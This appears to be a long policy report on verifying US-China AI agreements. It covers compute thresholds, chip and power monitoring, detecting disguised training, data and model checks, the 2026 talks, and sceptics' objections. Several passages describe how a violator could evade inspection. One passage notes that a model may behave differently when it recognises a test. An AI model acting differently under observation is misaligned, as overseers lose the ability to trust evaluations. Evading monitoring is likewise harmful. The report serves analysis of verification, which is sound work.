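| **Chips** | 20,000 | 16 |
| **Duration** | 193 days | 30 days |
| **Power** | About 20 megawatts | About 16 kilowatts |
| **Total operations** | 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

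The civilian run is about 8,000 times larger than the military adaptation. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a possible systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The civilian run used ten times that many operations, and the military adaptation used 1/800 as many.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared proposals for international agreements, four of which set thresholds. Two of the four would prohibit the civilian run because of its total computation. A third would prohibit it because the chips' combined top speed, 2 × 10^19 operations per second, is twice the permitted maximum. The fourth would allow it under licence. The strictest would also monitor runs above 10^22 operations and clusters of about sixteen H100s, so its rules would cover the military adaptation. But its inspectors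 would have to find the chips, and even 100 of them fit in a shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

### Four ways to break the agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, organises verification around four ways a company could violate an agreement. The company could make a false declaration about its run, describe the run truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks a rule, do undeclared work on chips the inspectors know about, or use chips they don't know about. The paper notes that a regime is only as strong as its weakest check, because a violator will choose the route with the least chance of detection.

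One proposal has six layers of verification. A complete version of any one layer could in principle address all four violations, with the others as backup.

| Layer | What it would do for the civilian run | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in the chips** | Chips sign records of the code and data they used | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features |
| **Network taps** | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
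| **Analogue sensors** | Meters record power and similar signals, while trusted computers repeat parts of the work | Unsolved technical problems |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff can safely report a false declaration | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| **National intelligence** | Each government uses its own spies and intercepts | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

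Governments could start the last three layers fairly quickly. Baker and colleagues expected the three technical layers to be open to circumvention until researchers made substantial progress. Ansari similarly found a year later that the hardware a treaty would need most is the least developed.

### Chips and electricity

Counting chips is the most mature check. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), inspectors could immediately visit the data centre, record its chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could show roughly where they are by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from the server. This would depend on a secret key inside each chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Neither method shows what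 the chips are doing.

Electricity use gives a rough idea of how much work the chips do. The civilian run would use about 93 gigawatt-hours, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) argues that inspectors could convert this into an approximate number of operations. Ansari rates coarse power monitoring as ready for use now. But the conversion depends on how efficiently the chips work, which the company knows better than the inspectors. If the chips achieved 33 percent of full speed instead of 30, they would perform an extra 10^25 operations in the same 193 days, enough for 800 military adaptations. A meter for the whole site might not show the difference.

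### Adding up the computation

Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty by asking the company to account for its chips' time. Over 193 days, 20,000 chips provide about 93 million chip-hours. The company would list every job, and the inspectors would check that the list was accurate and left too few spare hours for a forbidden run. They would also look for signs of hidden work, such as declared jobs that took longer or used more power than expected.

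An account of chip use accurate to within 1 percent would rule out a second large run. It could still miss about 80 military adaptations, because each needs only 11,520 chip-hours.

Inspectors could repeat part of a listed job to confirm that it is real. Developers save copies of a model's weights as training proceeds. An inspector could choose two successive copies at random, redo the training between them with the declared code and data, and check whether the result roughly matches the later copy. Repeating 1 percent of the civilian run would take only 200 chips working for as long as the company's 20,000.

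Those 200 chips would have to be somewhere both sides trusted. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster in which the inspectors supply and secure the chips while the inspected side controls what information leaves. They list building such clusters among the tasks still to do. They also warn that a company might fabricate results that pass the test, and that researchers need better ways to detect this.

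A chip could also count its own operations. The counters already in H100s are meant for debugging, so a chip's operator can interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even then, American inspectors might not trust a counter in a Huawei chip, and a Chinese company might suspect that an American counter has a hidden function.

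*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by monitoring the data centre's connections instead of its chips. Inspectors would record all traffic in and out of the building as hashes, short codes that change if the underlying data change. If they later had doubts, the company would have to show that its declared work matched the codes. The proposal does not cover undeclared data centres or whether the declared work was allowed.

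### Training or inference

The company would also use some of its chips to run finished models for customers. Inspectors would want to know that nobody was secretly training on those chips. Training repeats a cycle of calculation and weight updates, which affects how much current a chip draws.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a sensor could detect training by attaching a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recording 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A detection program learned only the patterns of permitted work, which in this test meant idling and inference, and flagged everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. Used as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training,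 half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

This is a strong result for one chip, but monitoring a data centre would be much harder. The model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts the disguise to the detector. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip produced one every 8.8 hours, 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 an hour.

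The method also depends on good recordings of permitted work. Some faulty recordings caused almost constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. Others caused the monitor to miss hidden training with no sign of a fault. Testing the monitor on known training exposed some of these silent failures but not all.

Kimpson also describes two other 2026 studies that taught classifiers using examples of both training and other work. The classifiers identified training with 97 and 98 percent accuracy. Detection fell as low as 43 percent when training was disguised in some unfamiliar ways, although an additional test in one study raised it to at least 98 percent.

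Scher and Thiergart think a physical restriction is promising. Inspectors could arrange the chips used for inference in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. The slow connections could carry the text that customers send and receive, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange in a big training run. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment. It would not stop a small run, because one group of 128 chips could complete the military adaptation in less than four days.

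The inspectors would learn little about the civilian run from this, because the company has already said that it is training a model. The current would probably look much the same whether the model was trained on product reviews or intelligence reports. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification too coarse to verify rules about particular types of training.

### The training data

To find out what the model was learning, the inspectors would have to examine the training data. They could repeat parts of the training to confirm that the declared data had produced the weights, then use software to search the data for prohibited material. The software could run inside the trusted cluster and output only whether the data complied, so the company would not have to hand over its data.

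Baker and colleagues say that their methods could verify a rule about 90 percent of a large model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about 100 percent, because a violation could involve very little computing. Suppose that a civilian run were divided into 8,000 equal parts, and one of them contained military data. Inspectors who repeated 80 parts at random would have a 1 percent chance of including that one. For a 95 percent chance, they would have to repeat 7,600 parts.

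The parties would also have to agree on what counted as military data, which would be difficult for a general language model because the public text it is trained on includes naval history, engineering textbooks and news about wars. Even if the company left out everything doubtful, the PLA could add its own data later if it had the weights.

### Tests of the finished model

Inspectors could instead test what the model can do. They would need to know that they had the right model, that neither side could steal the other's secrets, and that the tests measured something useful. Chips with confidential computing can help with the first two. They run only a program that both sides have approved, keep the model and the questions hidden, and sign the result. Nvidia and Huawei have introduced or announced versions of it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and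 OpenMined, a privacy nonprofit.

The security may not be good enough for rival governments. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of testing models is at an early stage.

Even a perfect test would measure a model's ability, not its purpose. Hickey gives the example of a medical diagnosis model, which could also help sort casualties on a battlefield. If the company's model performed well on military questions, the inspectors would learn only that it was a good general model.

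A treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Nuclear inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are trying to work out what a model has learned to do from its internal structure, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

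### People who would know

The company's staff might know more about the run's purpose than any instrument could show. An engineer might have heard that a PLA unit had asked for a particular ability, or seen an officer at a planning meeting. Many people also work on large models. Baker and colleagues report that OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and that Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. To encourage staff to come forward, Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous channels, financial rewards, and regular meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employer could not easily keep a witness away.

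A whistleblower programme in China would need Beijing to exempt reports to foreign inspectors from the National Intelligence Law and the revised Counter-Espionage Law, since both could apply to an employee who talked to them. Whistleblowers would also have to believe that the exemption was real.

A programme like this would also be much less useful against the military adaptation, because a few trusted people could carry it out. Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the staff that even large projects need.

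### Rules about purpose and rules about scale

These checks are much better at measuring how much computing the company did than at showing its purpose, which affects what kind of rule an agreement should contain.

A rule about purpose would let the company train a civilian model of any size but would forbid or limit military ones, so the inspectors would have to decide which kind this was. The company's PLA contracts would make them suspicious, but its chips, power use and test results would be consistent with either answer. They would probably restrict a shopping assistant if they relied on the contracts, and the rule would do little to restrict military models if they relied on the company's word.

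Governments could make military AI easier to tell from civilian AI by marking their military systems. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards such as watermarks or distinct hardware. But a government that wanted to hide a military project would leave off the mark.

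A rule about scale would apply to every run above, say, 10^25 operations. It might require a declaration, monitoring and safety tests, or prohibit runs above a higher limit. Fusion would matter much less under such a rule, because a company would have the same duties as an army institute. The company would gain nothing by calling its run civilian, and the inspectors would not need to investigate its customers.

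The rule would also catch a civilian company that intended to give its model to the PLA, since the run would be equally large. But it would not prevent the transfer, and the PLA could then use the finished model and adapt it on sixteen chips without breaking the rule. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their list of possible rules, noting that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

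Whether a scale rule is acceptable depends on what the two governments want to prevent. If they fear that one of them will build a far more capable model than anyone else has, the rule covers the step that currently needs the most computing. If they want to keep AI out of targeting or cyber operations, it would miss much of the relevant work. It may miss other dangers too, since Baker and colleagues doubt that a frontier model must run at large scale to be dangerous.

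A fixed threshold would also become outdated, because better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. The parties would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same models. Reasoning models can also gain abilities by computing longer during inference, without a new training run. At a threshold of 10^25 operations, inspectors would monitor large industrial sites. If it fell towards 10^22, they would have to search thousands of small clusters in universities, companies and army institutes. Military-civil fusion would then matter again, because inspectors could not monitor every cluster closely and would have to choose which owners to suspect.

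### The project that nobody declares

A scale rule applies to secret projects, but inspectors can enforce it only on computing they know about. The hardest case is a strategic project that uses undeclared chips. A government seeking a decisive advantage in AI would have an unusually strong reason to hide its work and more resources for hiding it than any company.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for finding data centres in satellite images identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed every smaller one. The main clue is cooling equipment, which is unusually large for the size of the building. A 20-megawatt site like the company's would probably be visible if nobody tried to conceal it.

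Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. At the speeds assumed above, 100,000 chips would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 39 days. The estimate of hidden capacity depends on one open-source study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public methods can.

Sales records set a different kind of limit. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million belong to owners in China that it has not identified. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for worldwide. The civilian run needs only 2 percent of that number.

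Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. This is practical for new chips because few companies can make advanced ones, but an agreement would have to cover Chinese factories as well as the Taiwanese firm TSMC, which makes most advanced chips. It would also have to deal with the chips already in use. Several sites can now train one model together, so an inspector could not dismiss a site just because it was too small for the whole run.

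Fusion could help such a project by giving the state access to companies' chips and engineers. If the work ran on chips that a company had declared, inspectors might notice hours of use that the company's account didn't explain, but they would have no account to check for an undeclared site.

Some of the commercial laboratories that develop China's most capable models have ambitions that a rival government might find alarming. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". These stated company goals are not evidence of a state project, but they do not rule one out, because a secret programme would not appear in company announcements.

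It may also be hard to tell when a company's work becomes a state project. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese developers' work partly to government policy priorities. Zhipu, for example, could pursue self-improving AI for commercial reasons while also doing what Beijing wanted.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes a form of deterrence in which, as Fujimoto and Benz summarise it, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would have to tell such a bid from ordinary commercial work, and a mistake could lead to an attack on a civilian data centre. Size would not be enough to tell them apart, since the imaginary company's run is both large and ordinary. A large undeclared site with no customers would be more worrying than a declared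 one that inspectors could visit. If governments judged projects this way, a company would have a reason to declare its run, because doing so would make it a less likely target.

### When better monitoring is better spying

More sensors would give the inspectors more confidence, but they would also reveal more about the company and the PLA work on its chips. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, that better monitoring could therefore make an agreement less likely. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a deal much like the imaginary one, in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance.

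Even limited data, such as regular reports on the company's chips, could show how often it runs experiments and how reliable its equipment is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records, these reports might show when its next model was due or how quickly China could mobilise computing in a crisis. Better AI would help the inspectors find a hidden run, but it would also help them draw these other conclusions, including from data they had collected years before.

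Daley describes a cycle that could follow. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand closer monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviets offered three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. Daley emphasises that neither number came from science alone, because each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

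Fusion would make the cycle worse, even under a scale rule. Because the company does work for the PLA, inspectors might learn which of its buildings the military depends on, as well as its commercial secrets. Beijing would therefore have a military reason to keep them out of an ordinary technology company.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Designers would separate the evidence that a rule requires from everything else a sensor records, and the inspected side could verify what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. In Kimpson's experiment, the inspector receives the sensor's whole recording of the chip's current, which also shows when work starts and stops. A filtered version might keep the recording in a sealed device that both sides had examined and send out only an alarm.

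Daley cites research that reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but he considers it unproven that filtering would work against a hostile state. Filtering would also not affect what intelligence agencies learned by other means. He expects his remedies to slow the cycle but not end it.

He also wants experts to test claims that an agreement is unverifiable, using methods and assumptions that both sides accepted in advance. Opponents then could not treat every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw. A panel trusted by both sides would handle the more sensitive tests and publish its conclusions without explaining how to cheat.

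The testing could start before an agreement is reached. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is changing too quickly for that timetable and proposes short rounds of testing that national or unofficial teams could begin separately.

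## The 2026 US-China talks and proposals for mutual checks

The US and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026, after a gap of two years. Officials had met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November then-President Joe Biden agreed with Xi that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed when the US presidency changed hands. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the main reason was that the generalist diplomats and White House staff who ran the talks had neither technical knowledge of advanced models nor authority over them.

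### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|
| **May, Beijing** | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| **September, Washington** | Another session of the dialogue by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| **November, Shenzhen** | According to American officials, human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and a promise of joint safety rules |

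China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the May agreement but gave no details of what the dialogue would cover, The Standard reported in *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina.

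In September each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". Otherwise the texts nearly match, and in both the governments promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. In its account of the summit, China added that AI "must be kept under human control".

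On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to a longer copy of that report on ChinaTechNews. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

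Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). AsiaOne's report on the interview does not mention the exchange of testing practices that Bessent had forecast. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would draw up AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the military agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

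In a single interview, Bessent first described the military agreement as covering "any" military decision, then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would bar a drone from choosing even one target by itself, while the second might allow it if a person had launched the operation. Neither version limits how far a commander may rely on a model's advice. The American strikes on Iran, for which Claude helped to select targets, would apparently have complied if officers made the decisions.

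### No checks so far

None of the published terms provides for verification. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September measures have no means of enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstanding, rather than arms control. She wrote before the Shenzhen meeting, but Bessent described no checks on the November agreement either.

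The November agreement would be hard to check. An inspector would have to watch officers at work in a command post, and even then might not be able to tell whether they approved a decision carefully or by reflex. But fusion makes little difference to this kind of rule, which applies to the armed forces' conduct, so nobody has to decide whether the company that built the model is civilian.

The two governments keep civilian and military matters partly apart. The AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. Just before the September summit, Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York, where American officials proposed that the two countries set up a way to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI exchange as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. On a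 separate military track, the two sides agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

It is unclear which track would handle an incident that fell under both. If an automated hacking tool that a PLA unit had built on Alibaba's Qwen spread out of control, for example, Beijing could treat this as a company's accident or as a military matter. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes holding one dialogue with military and non-military subgroups, and using existing defence channels, such as the telephone link between the two defence ministries, for military AI. This arrangement would work reasonably well despite fusion, because a hotline only requires each government to decide which office answers it.

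Verification would need offices with both technical expertise and authority. The Asia Society describes a gap in both capitals between the people who understand advanced models and the people who can give orders about them. In Washington, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing models, but it cannot control their release. In Beijing, at least eight ministries and other bodies, including the PLA, have a stake in the subject, and none is clearly in charge of judging the risks of advanced models.

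If MIIT, China's industry ministry, arranged inspections, American officials would be relying on the same ministry whose links to Alibaba and Baidu the Pentagon counted against both companies.

Chinese officials could raise a similar doubt. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has the longest record of classified model testing of any American agency. It has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. A June 2026 executive order also set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, led by national security agencies. Washington is unlikely to share the thresholds used in these tests with Beijing, so the exchange of testing practices may have to leave out some of the most important tests.

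### Three approaches to verification

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that brings Chinese and Western AI scientists together, published a more ambitious plan. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by twelve Chinese and Western authors, examines how to turn goals for AI into "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses three complementary ways of checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues present this as groundwork, writing that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and companies.

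A checkable claim is narrower than a promise to use AI responsibly. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment and so has an interest in the idea, gives examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*: that a set of chips is running only finished models, that the model in use is one that passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Fusion obscures a model's purpose and customers, but none of these claims is about either, so inspectors could check them in the same way at Alibaba and at a PLA institute, provided the PLA let them in.

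Other work on auditing, cryptography and monitoring gives an idea of what each approach could ask of a Chinese company:

| Approach | What the company might have to do | Main difficulty in China |
|---|---|---|
| **Oversight** | Open its private records and systems to outside assessors | Assessors could learn about its PLA customers |
| **Proof** | Supply mathematical evidence that it ran what it declared | The evidence covers only the computing it declares |
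| **Infrastructure** | Accept monitoring devices in its data centres | The devices may reveal more than the rule requires |

Oversight is closest to the audit inspections that Beijing already allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine a developer's systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify its conduct continuously, with methods meant to withstand deliberate deception. As with company accounts, Beijing would probably want Chinese assessors to act as intermediaries between the company and foreign auditors.

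Cryptographic proofs would be less intrusive. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a company could use one to prove that it had trained a model with the declared program while keeping the weights and data secret. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed this and other ways of getting evidence without full access to a developer's systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). A Chinese company with military customers may find zero-knowledge proofs the easiest approach to accept, since inspectors would learn only that the claim is true. But a proof about one training run wouldn't cover chips the company never disclosed, so inspectors would still have to count its hardware.

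Infrastructure checks would address that weakness by monitoring the hardware. Amodo is building a trial system on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It combines network taps with a system that reruns parts of the computation. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. A Chinese company would have to let such devices stay on its network for as long as the agreement lasted. Both trials use Nvidia chips, but some Chinese laboratories are moving to Huawei's, so engineers would have to repeat much of the testing on Chinese hardware.

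### Chinese scholars who want checks

Some Chinese experts also argue that a promise is not enough. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks cooperation should come before trust is rebuilt. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong notes that the two sides in the Cold War used seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions.

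Dong proposes that outside testers measure a model's most dangerous abilities before release, such as writing attack code, spreading dangerous knowledge and deceiving people. After release, the system would keep records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, and nobody could alter these records unnoticed. Scientists from China, the United States and other countries would decide together what to test. Dong accepts that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and concludes that checks must be continuous and assume that someone will try to cheat.

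Dong also uses the argument against Washington, complaining that American institutions write the safety standards for American companies' models and that access to the strongest models follows political alliances. But Dong applies it to China too, conceding that a safety pledge without outside verification offers Washington "scant reassurance, however sincere it may be". The proposals concern the safety of a model and do not mention the PLA. A Chinese company could pass all of Dong's tests and still sell the model to the army, though the agreement would have succeeded if its aim was to keep dangerous models from criminals.

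Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wants the two countries to share incident reports and testing methods on equal terms, and says that China would not join "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". Cai also warns against using AI security as a reason for "securitizing civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services" and scientific exchange. The fear is that an inspector who cannot tell civilian from military work will treat all of it as military.

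Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua, calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow exchanges on subjects such as safety testing. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and add more detailed limits. As aisafetychina notes, these views are not official policy, though they help shape the debate in China. Tsinghua and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, according to a June 2026 report by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Lu Chuanying, who contributed an essay to that report, also co-wrote the Safe AI Forum paper.

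### The case for signing nothing

The sceptics doubt that any of this could support a binding agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the fullest case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. The National Institute for Public Policy, a security think tank in Virginia, published the article in July and again, with small additions, in its journal. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes a milder case. It appeared the week before the May summit and advised American officials to talk to Beijing without signing anything.

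Much of their argument concerns AI itself, whoever builds it. Dodge and Hochberg say that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, while AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design in one day "with no inspectable change in inventory". R Street adds that AI has no equivalent of the naval tonnage that diplomats limited in 1922, and that nobody could tell a research programme that kept to a treaty from one that broke it. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of their article that contains the counting argument, from ideas that came up in a conversation between the model and one of them.)

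This objection is strong against a treaty that allows civilian models and bans military ones, but weaker against a limit on scale, because inspectors can measure scale much better than purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose such a limit. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips, while people kept access to today's AI applications. They aim to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans before it is safe, so the cap would apply whatever a run's purpose.

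Dodge and Hochberg had already argued that computing time cannot be inspected or capped, but their own policy depends on controlling it. They want Washington and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild". They also report serious gaps in the existing controls. Singapore, for example, has charged three men over servers that allegedly went to a false destination, and at least eleven Chinese organisations sought restricted American chips through cloud services. A ban on chips will be hard to enforce if officials cannot track them well enough to enforce a cap on computing time.

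Undetected Chinese cheating would do more damage under a shared cap than under export controls, because the cap would require American companies to hold back. Under export controls, those companies continue at full speed whether or not some chips get through. Export controls also don't require Beijing's agreement.

### Would Beijing cheat?

The sceptics' other main objection is that China would not comply. Dodge and Hochberg write that Beijing wants AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, whereas the Communist Party would make sure Chinese organisations ignored it. They compare this with Germany after the First World War and with the Soviet Union.

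Most supporters of an agreement share this distrust, which is a reason to demand checks. Scher and colleagues make verification central because they assume that the two sides do not trust each other. When an interviewer asked JD Vance, the American vice-president, about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too (cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). Better verification could partly address that concern.

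Mutual checks would not fully answer the sceptics' objection, as their own examples show. According to Dodge and Hochberg, other countries knew that Germany was breaking the Versailles treaty and did nothing. R Street's two cases need different remedies. Japan left the naval treaty system openly in 1934, after its rivals had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. Inspectors could not have prevented that, but a long notice period, or limits that the others could quickly lift, might have reduced the harm. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while building a huge secret programme, which is the kind of cheating that inspections are meant to find.

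Supporters have done less work on what happens after a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their study of verification covers how to detect violations but not how to respond to them. They also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. They accept that sovereignty and commercial interests may block an agreement before technical obstacles do.

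Dodge and Hochberg also argue that a rule slowing everyone would help China catch up, because China is behind in advanced models and in the hardware to run them. This argument would hold even if every check worked, because it rests on a judgement about whether America gains more from its lead than it would from moving slowly. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September summit that researchers need time to learn how to control AI and that the two countries could create that time together. IFP, another Washington think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government in July to prepare for "pacing" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP wants American officials to use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, but the published September and November terms contain no commitment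 to do so.

### Which objections depend on fusion

Neither Dodge and Hochberg nor R Street bases the case against a treaty on military-civil fusion. Their point that weapons and commerce use the same AI applies equally to an American laboratory that works for the Pentagon, and they would still oppose a treaty if China ended fusion. Fusion makes cheating easier, but inspectors could respond by applying the same checks to companies and army institutes.

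Fusion is a much bigger problem for a treaty limited to military AI. Fujimoto and Benz propose international monitoring of the computing used to develop military AI systems, and leave out general-purpose models because monitoring them would be more contentious. This is sensible, since companies would worry less about their secrets and governments less about their economies. But the PLA could then move a project to a commercial data centre, or wait for a company to publish a suitable model and adapt it on a few chips. To prevent the first, inspectors would have to enter the companies that the treaty was meant to leave alone, and they could do little about the second.

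A cautious dialogue can avoid this problem by restricting nothing. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that officials exchange technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, and that technical experts attend along with senior officials. It would keep export controls and policy on open-source models out of the talks. Cai would also protect open-source models from security rules. This approach would make the talks easier to sustain, but they would not address open-source models, the most visible way that civilian AI has reached the PLA.
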